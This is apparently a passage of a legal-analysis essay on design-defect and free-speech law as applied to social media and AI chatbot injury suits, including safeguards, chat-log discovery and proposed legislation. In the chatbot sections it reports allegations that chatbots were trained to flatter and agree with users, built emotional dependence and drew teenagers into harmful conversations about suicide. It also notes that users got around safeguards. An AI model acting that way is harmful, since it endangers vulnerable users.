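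Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, wrote that the decision might mean Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. He thought it more likely that the immunity still applies when the alleged defect produces content from other users, which would cover most lawsuits. The difference mattered a great deal to people suing over addictive apps, because an endless feed needs posts to fill it.

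### From Instagram's features to a $17.1 billion settlement

Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 over Instagram features that the state said made children use the app compulsively. The features included about 40 types of notification that were on by default, feeds that never end, and posts that disappear after a day. The state also alleged that Meta had added a short delay when users refreshed their feeds, to build anticipation the way a slot machine does.

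In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held unanimously on 10 April that Section 230 didn't bar the state's suit. The court said a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it is based both on the company passing on information and on harm caused by the content of that information. The claim over Instagram's features didn't meet the second condition, because the state alleged that the features hooked children whatever the posts contained. Other claims concerned Meta's own assurances that Instagram was safe.

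The state had relied on *Lemmon*, but the court didn't adopt its reasoning. It pointed out that the Speed Filter was dangerous even if nobody posted the result, whereas Instagram's features control how Meta publishes posts. The court left open whether a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 just by calling something a product defect. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) complained that the ruling severely limits, or perhaps eliminates, the immunity in Massachusetts. *Massachusetts High Court* (Volokh, 2026) noted that the court hadn't decided whether Meta broke state law or whether it has a First Amendment defence.

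By then a Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. The verdict came on 25 March 2026, the day the Supreme Court decided Cox. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The Daily Journal reported that they split 10 to 2 on negligence and found that both companies had acted with malice.

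In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* explains that she had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects, and that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's features caused harm regardless of content. She also rejected the free speech defence. In her view, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protects a platform's editorial choices, didn't address harm from its design. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

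Plaintiffs have also had setbacks. The second plaintiff due for trial in Los Angeles settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, but dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to the Daily Journal. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

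States have won much larger sums than individuals. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided suing Meta as a publisher. In August a judge also found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, Tech Policy Press reported.

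That month Meta also went on trial in Oakland against four states. Meta had tried to appeal first, but the Ninth Circuit said it had no jurisdiction yet, because Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The Massachusetts court had allowed an immediate appeal on the same issue. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, a company that relies on Section 230 may have to go through a full trial before an appeals court considers its defence.

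Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began. It agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Teenagers would generally be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the deal still needed Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's approval in late August.

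Meta's settlement sets no precedent. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that it also doesn't end the suits by individuals and school districts or restrict endless scrolling. But it shows other companies how expensive a design claim can become once it gets to trial. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers wouldn't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

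### The same argument against chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company and Google, and in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. According to Bloomberg Government, she also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, and a consumer fraud claim alleging that the chatbots presented themselves as real people or licensed professionals. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury or appeals court considered her approach.

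In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents make a similar argument about GPT-4o, the model he used. They say OpenAI designed it to remember personal details, imitate empathy and agree with users, and that these features made Adam dependent on it. OpenAI answered that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to get help.

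Other families have since made related claims. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The suit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If this is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that he misused the product.

| Case | Alleged defect | Defence | Stage in early December 2026 |
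|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Characters that seemed human, with too little protection for children | Free speech; an app isn't a product | Settled after most claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Memory, imitated empathy and constant agreement | Misuse; ChatGPT is a service; Section 230 | Pending in San Francisco; no trial yet |
| Florida v. OpenAI | A dangerous product without adequate warnings | Probably free speech and lack of duty, as in the widow's suit | Pending; apparently no ruling |
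| Eight states v. OpenAI | Flattery and imitated emotion that build dependence, behind false claims of safety | OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users | Filed 14 October; apparently no ruling |

The eight states' main charge is deception, so they depend less than the families do on proving a defect. They object, for example, to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and that Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The closest precedent is the Massachusetts claim over Meta's assurances about Instagram. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a judge could rule for the states on deception without deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

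### Two tests for a defect

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Jurors can judge this without expert testimony in simple cases, such as when a soft drink bottle explodes. The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse.

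In California, a plaintiff can use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court refused to require this in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test. The same chatbot could therefore be legally defective in one state but not in another.

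Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot he wants to die. Over several hours, it tells him it understands him better than his family does, and it ends each reply with a question that invites another message. Under the consumer expectations test, his parents could argue that nobody expects a homework helper to turn a child away from his family. The developer could reply that chatbots are too new and complicated for people to have settled expectations about how they handle a crisis. The parents seem to have the better argument if the chatbot encouraged him. If it only missed an ambiguous hint, jurors would probably need experts to explain what a good system could have detected.

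Under the second test, the parents would probably propose a safer design. The obvious one would have the chatbot end the conversation, but this could also be dangerous, because a lonely teenager might feel that even the chatbot had rejected him. A more careful design would have the chatbot keep replying but refuse to discuss methods, stop inviting further messages and keep offering to connect him to a person.

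Some invented figures show why the choice matters. Suppose 100,000 users a year reach this point and 50 of them die. Ending every conversation would save 20 of the 50 but lead to 15 other deaths, a net gain of 5 lives. The more careful design would save 18 and lead to 3 other deaths, a net gain of 15. Parents who proposed the careful design would have a much stronger case, especially if it cost little and rarely bothered people writing fiction or grieving.

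The parents might still lose on causation. The careful design would have saved 18 of the 50 people who died, or 36 per cent. A plaintiff normally has to show that the victim would more likely than not have lived, so these figures alone wouldn't be enough. They would need evidence about their own son, such as a message saying he would have stopped if the chatbot had told him to.

OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT may not help it much under either test. In *Lemmon*, the Ninth Circuit cited a Wisconsin case that requires makers to foresee reasonable misuse as well as proper use. A teenager ignoring an age rule is about as foreseeable as a driver ignoring a speed limit. A user deliberately getting around safeguards is less foreseeable, though a jury might disagree if a simple excuse was enough to get around them.

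### The free speech defence

The social media rulings avoided Section 230 by treating the features as harmful regardless of the posts' content. That approach is hard to apply when the harmful feature is the chatbot's conversation. Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, details the developers' defence in the Free Speech Center article.

Tone starts with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits both statutes and damages awards in private lawsuits. The next case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, brought by two people who needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that a book's paper and binding may be a product but its ideas are not, and that the publisher had no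 duty to check the facts.

Courts have applied much the same reasoning to other media. They rejected suits that blamed a suicide on Dungeons & Dragons, another on an Ozzy Osbourne song, and the Columbine school shooting on video games. More recently, a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide that followed the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager who kills herself. The family tried to avoid the older cases by blaming the algorithm that recommended the show to vulnerable children. The court rejected this argument, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

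Tone also argues that the reasons for strict product liability don't apply to words. A carmaker can test an accelerator pedal that a driver can't inspect, but an author can't predict what every reader will do, and readers can judge an idea and reject it. Like the court in Zeran, he worries that fear of lawsuits would make companies block useful material, in this case whole subjects such as medicines or household chemicals.

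Tone compares a chatbot's advice to advice from a stranger. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, and the visitor drowned. The court held that the man wasn't liable for the taunts, because a mentally competent adult can decide for himself. Tone accepts that some cases are harder. Courts have allowed claims over a "gun for hire" advertisement and a detailed manual for contract killers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who coaches a robber through a particular robbery. He also thinks ordinary injury law can deal with an AI agent that breaks into a computer system.

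One reply is that a chatbot's output may not be speech at all. Judge Conway wrote that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes the argument that people speak only if they know what they have said, while a developer doesn't know what its model will tell any particular user. This reply is incomplete because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A user who asks about cancer treatment has an interest in the answer even if no human composed it.

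The distinction that the court in *Winter* drew between books and aeronautical charts is more useful to plaintiffs. Other courts had treated charts as products because pilots rely on them as technical tools, much like a compass. The *Winter* court suggested that software might be similar to a chart when it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that calculates a drug dose looks rather like a chart, but what happened in the suicide cases is closer to a discussion of whether life is worth living, which looks more like a book.

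Plaintiffs can also point out that a book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot responds to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. They can cite a 2019 decision in which the Massachusetts high court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. A developer could respond that in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, though it allowed the state to punish people who assist in one. The developer would add that Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do.

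The comparison with a stranger's advice fits many of these suits poorly because the victims were children. The Pennsylvania court relied on the visitor being a competent adult, but Sewell Setzer was 14, Adam Raine was 16 and Mathias Habib was 15. Their ages help the families most when the company knew, or could easily have found out, that the user was a child.

### Where design ends and speech begins

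Judge Kuhl could separate Instagram's features from its posts because Meta built the features and other people wrote the posts. A chatbot's personality and its sentences both come from training. In one common method, people or software score a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If answers that agree with the user score higher, the model becomes more agreeable on every subject, including suicide.

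Hilbert argues that responsibility should follow the choice of what a system will optimise, because a person always makes that choice before the system starts to learn. On this view, rewarding agreement is a design decision that a jury can judge as it would the strength of a car's brakes. A developer would say it is closer to a magazine editor choosing a sympathetic tone for an advice column. The model also has no separate part that a safer version could leave out, so a safer version would have to say different things.

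The Massachusetts test shows why it is difficult to treat a harmful output as a design defect. If parents sue over what a chatbot told their son, they are blaming the developer for passing on words and the words for causing the harm. The test defines this as treating the developer as a publisher. Section 230 probably still wouldn't apply, because the words came from the developer's own system. But a finding that the words were the developer's own would strengthen its free speech defence.

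In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to the platform's own standards. That leaves room for a family to argue that a model trained to keep people talking expresses no view and is simply a device for increasing use. The developer could point to its written rules on how the model should behave, which look more like an editorial policy. The outcome might therefore depend on internal evidence. If it showed that the company made its model agreeable because test users came back more often, the company would have a weaker claim to be expressing anything.

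Some features are easier to separate from speech than others. A judge can require an age check or a limit on late-night use without considering what the chatbot says, and the social media rulings support such claims. Memory is harder to separate because it does harm mainly through the replies it makes possible. A claim that the model was too sympathetic to a boy's despair is about the words themselves, so the plaintiff would probably need to rely on a case like Carter. The suits against OpenAI combine all of these claims, which should help them survive an early motion to dismiss. Trial would be harder, because a judge might have to tell jurors to consider the memory feature but ignore what the chatbot wrote.

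### What copyright contributes

A developer could cite the fair use rulings to argue that a model's answers are speech, so a jury can't treat them like faulty brakes. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both gave weight to the new expression that models help create, and the developer could present this as a finding that models exist to produce expression. But neither judge had to decide whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers, and Chhabria's point was partly about the expression of the people who use the model.

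Plaintiffs could respond by citing *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. They could argue that text with no author also has no speaker, and so isn't protected speech. This doesn't follow, because copyright and the First Amendment protect different things. Facts can't be copyrighted, for example, but the First Amendment still protects a newspaper that prints them.

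The copyright argument that users are responsible because AI is a general-purpose tool could hurt developers in injury cases. It relies on the Betamax case, which concerned video recorders, and a video recorder is plainly a product. Sony's win wouldn't have protected it from liability for a badly designed recorder that caught fire. A developer that calls its model a tool in a copyright case therefore makes it harder to argue in an injury case that it sells only a service or only expresses ideas. Cox is safer for developers to cite because it concerned internet connections, which are a service.

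No court in these design cases appears to have relied on an AI copyright ruling. This means little for *Lemmon* and *Garcia*, which came before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Massachusetts decision is better evidence because it came ten months after those two rulings and two weeks after *Cox*, and the court interpreted "publisher" using libel law and earlier Section 230 cases. Judge Kuhl's June order also depended on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

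This absence supports the separation view, but only modestly. Instagram's features have nothing to do with training on books, so the judges had little reason to mention fair use. Judges have also issued very few rulings on chatbots, and settlements like Garcia's prevent more. Lawyers who write about both subjects also mostly treat them separately. Bloomberg Government's article discusses design liability and training data under separate headings, and Boies Schiller Flexner treats the social media cases as the preview of AI injury suits. For a family suing over a chatbot, an appeals court's decision on the Los Angeles verdict would probably matter more than Judge Stein's ruling on fair use.

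## What do safeguards and chat records prove in court?

A family that sues over a chatbot's design has to show that the developer could have built something safer, while the developer wants to show how much it did to prevent harm. Both will probably rely on the filters and training that stop a model from giving certain answers, and on the stored conversations that show how well those safeguards worked. Almost any safeguard can help either side. Copyright lawyers have argued about this kind of evidence since 2023.

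| | How a filter can help the developer | How it can hurt the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright suit | Copies didn't reach the public, which supports fair use; the company evidently didn't want infringement | The company controls what its model produces and could have blocked the copying sooner |
| Injury suit | The company took reasonable care | A safer design was feasible, and the company left it out or used it only for something else |

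### Filters for books and lyrics

In Bartz, the filters helped Anthropic. They checked what users typed and what Claude produced. Judge Alsup compared them to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book a searcher can see, which had helped Google win its fair use case.

A filter can also be evidence about intent, which copyright owners have had to prove for contributory infringement since Cox. The lack of filters counted against Grokster, so an AI company with a working filter has a good argument that it didn't intend infringement.

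In November 2023, the music publishers suing Anthropic asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending, to keep its filters in place. They renewed the request after the case moved from Tennessee to California. At a hearing, Judge Lee strongly recommended that the two sides settle this part themselves, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024). They did, and she signed Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025.

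Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails on current models and to apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It may change them as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails aren't blocking lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in detail, saying when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can ask Lee to intervene quickly, and she can enforce the agreement.

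Lee's signature doesn't mean she found the guardrails adequate or thought the law required them. Both sides agreed that nothing in the document was an admission of fault. They did not settle the publishers' other request, a ban on using their lyrics to train future models, which Lee refused in March 2025. At the earlier hearing she was keenly interested in whether Anthropic's intentions should affect fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*. If she thinks intentions should count, the guardrails may matter again when she rules on fair use.

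Both sides now cite the guardrails as evidence. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic told Lee it had long used them to block lyrics and later strengthened them. The publishers answer that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls Claude's outputs and so makes the copies itself. They also argue that Bartz is different because the judge there had no infringing output to consider (PayAuthors).

The publishers' argument about control would give a company with no guardrails a better defence, because it would have less control over its model. Stratton Oakmont similarly favoured services that didn't moderate. Lee could avoid this problem by deciding who made the copy based on who trained and ran the model, as the Munich court did, rather than on the filter.

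An injury lawyer could still use the agreement. Anthropic promised a court to maintain a safeguard in models it hadn't built yet, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a similar promise about suicide safeguards would be unworkable. The notice procedure also creates a dated record of each failure and what the company decided to do about it.

### Lyrics are easier to detect than despair

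Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on copying, included a Bloom filter, according to a Ukrainian press report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. A copying filter of this general kind cuts protected texts into short, overlapping runs of words and stores a compact numerical trace of each run. It then cuts up every answer in the same way and looks for matches. A Bloom filter never misses a run that the developer has stored, though it occasionally reports a match by mistake. Changing a few words can defeat it, though the answer then also copies less of the protected text.

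A developer cannot list in advance every dangerous sentence that might appear in a conversation about suicide, so it needs software that estimates whether a user is in danger. This software will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are dangerous, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

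This supports OpenAI's likely reply to the Raines, who point out that ChatGPT refuses to print song lyrics. The reply is much weaker if the software had already flagged the user many times. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If so, OpenAI already had a detector, and the jury would only need to decide whether the company should have done more with the results.

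The 1,800 refusals that OpenAI cites in the Tumbler Ridge cases have the same problem, because each is also evidence that the system detected something wrong with this user's requests.

### Improvements made after the harm

Companies often improve a product after it hurts someone. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a later measure would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise delay repairs.

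A plaintiff can still use the improvement to show that a precaution was feasible, or that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, if the defendant disputes the point. If a developer concedes that it could have added a suicide filter earlier, the plaintiff therefore can't use the new filter to prove feasibility. The plaintiff can also use the improvement to contradict a witness, such as an executive who testifies that the company could have done nothing more. Judges usually read this exception narrowly, because almost any defence witness says something that a later improvement seems to contradict.

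The rule doesn't cover measures the company took before the injury. OpenAI appears to have been blocking copied text well before Adam Raine died in April 2025, so the rule shouldn't stop his parents from citing those blocks.

California protects manufacturers less. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), a man injured in a vehicle accident blamed an aluminium gearbox, and the maker later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because it read the state's rule against such evidence as covering negligence but not strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would fix a defect even if juries could hear about the fix, since leaving the defect in place would lead to many more lawsuits.

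Oddly, the rules on using later safeguards as evidence differ between state and federal court in San Francisco. The Raines are suing in state court, so they can probably tell the jury about the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 as evidence of a defect, but not of negligence. The Tumbler Ridge families are in federal court, where Rule 407 bars using such measures to prove either.

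Rule 407 could matter in the lyrics case too. If Anthropic strengthened its guardrails after the alleged copying, the rule might prevent the publishers from using the change to show fault. But they mainly want to show control, a purpose the rule permits.

Most federal courts treat a repair differently from an investigation. Rule 407 prevents plaintiffs from using a new filter to prove that the developer was at fault, but it usually doesn't exclude the internal report that explained why the filter was needed. A developer that carefully investigates a death may therefore give the family more useful evidence than if it had quietly changed a setting.

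### The fight over ChatGPT conversations

The publishers suing OpenAI in Manhattan want to know how often ChatGPT copied their articles, and the most direct evidence is in its conversations with users. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output records that it would otherwise delete from then on. She ended this requirement for new chats, effective late September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

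The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later for 120 million. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected the offer, and in November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

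In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI warned Wang of a "dangerous precedent" that would let anyone suing an AI company demand tens of millions of chats. OpenAI argued that courts don't let people suing Google look through millions of strangers' emails. It also made its case to the public in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), which pointed out that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, some for very personal matters.

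The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". They also pointed to the lyrics case, where Anthropic had offered 5 million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) replied that the judge in that case never had to decide whether such a broad handover was appropriate.

Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, applying a deferential standard and finding them neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that he relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying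 details and an existing order limiting who could see the material. Wang had ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors in the class action (OpenAI, 2025).

In March, Wang added 88 million conversations from before OpenAI installed its filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing these with later conversations can show how often ChatGPT copied text with and without the filter. A family could similarly ask for conversations from before and after a change in how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users.

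In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't readily search its records, even though by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations without personal details and had tools to search them. They also accuse it of deleting billions of conversations, some of them after Wang's preservation order. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to accept as fact that ChatGPT systematically copied their work.

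OpenAI called these allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). It told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026) and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion.

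Wang had already criticised OpenAI on narrower points. She called its first version of the sample "unusable" because it contained 19 billion redactions. She also found that OpenAI had impeded the questioning of one of its engineers, and she ordered another three and a half hours of questioning, according to a press report reposted by Currier.

The dispute affects one of OpenAI's most useful numbers, its expert's count of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. The publishers say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chats originally selected, including more than a million because it had deleted the originals. They argue that the sample therefore contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online. But even if a million missing chats had contained verbatim copying at 100 times the rate of the others, the total would be about 143, which is six times as many but still only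 about 7 per million chats.

### What an injured family could ask for

No injury ruling appears to have cited the orders on ChatGPT records yet. The closest connection is in the Raines' complaint, which quotes a transcript of 26 June 2025 in which OpenAI described how it trains ChatGPT to detect risky requests. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's lawyer told the court on the same day that the company's stored chats were "not something that can be searched". Both statements could be true, because a model can refuse a request as it arrives even if nobody can find that conversation later. A jury might still ask why a company that could recognise dangerous conversations couldn't search its records for them.

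A family can often read the victim's chats on a phone or computer. The Manhattan orders would help more with getting other people's conversations, which might show that OpenAI knew about a pattern or that a safer setting had worked. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05 per cent of messages showed signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share of conversations showed such signs, a random sample of 20 million would include about 10,000 that did. An injury lawyer could therefore learn more from the sample than a publisher looking for a few copied passages could.

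The family could also make a narrower request, for conversations about self-harm with users whom OpenAI believed to be under 18. It could point out that OpenAI itself proposed searching the conversations first in the Manhattan case. But these conversations would be much more sensitive than questions about the news, and a detailed account of someone's life can identify them even with their name removed. A California judge would also have to consider the right to privacy in the state's constitution, which protects people against companies as well as the government.

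Punishing OpenAI in the copyright case might not help families much. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37, a judge can penalize a party by treating a fact as established "for purposes of the action", meaning only in that lawsuit. A family suing separately couldn't rely on a fact Judge Stein had established this way. The evidence about Project Giraffe would be more useful, because the family would then know which tools and datasets to ask about.

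### Do lawsuits discourage companies from looking for risks?

If OpenAI had never searched for copied text, the publishers couldn't accuse it of hiding the searches. The same reasoning might discourage a company from testing how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

There is limited evidence for this worry. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that, after earlier internal research leaked, company lawyers had interfered with studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied it. Some evidence from hospitals points the other way. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating errors openly and telling patients about them, new malpractice claims fell by about a third, although claims were also falling elsewhere in the state.

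OpenAI's behaviour suggests a third possibility, that a company keeps researching safety but does so through its lawyers, so the public and other developers may not learn of the dangers it finds. According to the publishers, OpenAI continued to evaluate copying after The New York Times sued. They also cite a record in which OpenAI said its outside lawyers had directed some of the work, which could let it claim legal privilege. Wang has so far declined to make OpenAI hand over or list the evaluations it ran after the suits began.

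Companies can also keep fewer records. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it longer than necessary. Keeping less data would protect most users, but it could leave a family with only what was on the victim's phone. *OpenAI tried to thwart evidence collection in US suits, per unsealed claims* (Whitford, 2026) reports an allegation by the publishers that OpenAI deleted more data and added filters to stop them from collecting evidence.

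How much a company gains by not testing for flaws depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. In an invented example, a test costs $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The flaw would do $50 million of harm, but the company could fix it for $4 million. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs $1.8 million on average.

| Rule | Average cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
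|---|---|---|
| The company pays only if it knew about the flaw | Nothing | Don't test |
| The company pays if a reasonable test would have found the flaw | $10 million | Test |
| The same rule, but families can prove their case only one time in ten | $1 million | Don't test |

Aiding and abetting roughly follows the first rule, although courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it. Negligence follows the second. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product, and must test it. The third row shows the practical danger, because a company that never looked for the harm leaves the family with little evidence. In this example, testing costs the company less than not testing once families can prove their case more than 18 per cent of the time.

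Courts can improve those odds by making companies keep evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit already has a duty to preserve relevant records, and if it destroys electronic ones to deprive the other side of them, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. But the duty covers only records that exist. Preservation can also become very broad, as it did when Wang's order made OpenAI keep the deleted chats of people who had never asked ChatGPT about the news. A judge in an injury case could make the company keep less, such as the safety flags, the test results and a working copy of the model that the victim used.

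A working copy of the original model and its settings might be the most valuable evidence. Courts usually want proof that a test would have revealed the danger before they hold a company liable for not running it. With the working copy, experts could rerun the victim's conversation thousands of times, repeat the test with a safer setting, and compare the number of dangerous replies.

The copyright case suggests this could be difficult in practice. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data only on its own equipment in a room in San Francisco. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines.

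## Will legislatures settle the matter before courts do?

A new statute could make many of these arguments unnecessary, as Section 230 did for libel in 1996. The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. California has a short statute about a single defence. Congress has considered proposals to expand developers' liability and proposals to limit it, but hasn't passed any.

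### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed American proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers and classify every AI system as a product, so OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. A family could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, however careful it had been. The bill covers emotional distress and financial loss as well as physical injury, and developers couldn't use their terms and conditions to make people give up their rights.

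The definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour in the finished system. A family could therefore argue that including hazardous documents was a design failure, even if a copyright judge had ruled that copying them was fair use. The family would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Durbin and Hawley attached this requirement to the negligence claim and wrote no separate design test for strict liability, so judges would have to decide whether it applies there too. The bill also contains a malfunction rule like the one Ramakrishnan wants, which would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect normally causes.

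But the bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a developer could still argue that a chatbot's answer was someone else's information. The senators state in the findings that their rules don't implicate expressive speech, but Congress can't settle a First Amendment question with a finding, and a developer would still raise the free speech defence.

Under the AI LEAD Act, states could keep or pass stronger protections. Durbin and Hawley explain in their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier death. That would help families who haven't sued yet, but not the Raines in their existing case. The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists nothing after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

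### Less immunity or more

Hawley had tried to deal with Section 230 in 2023, when he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an exception for any claim that involves generative AI. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and it lapsed in January 2025.

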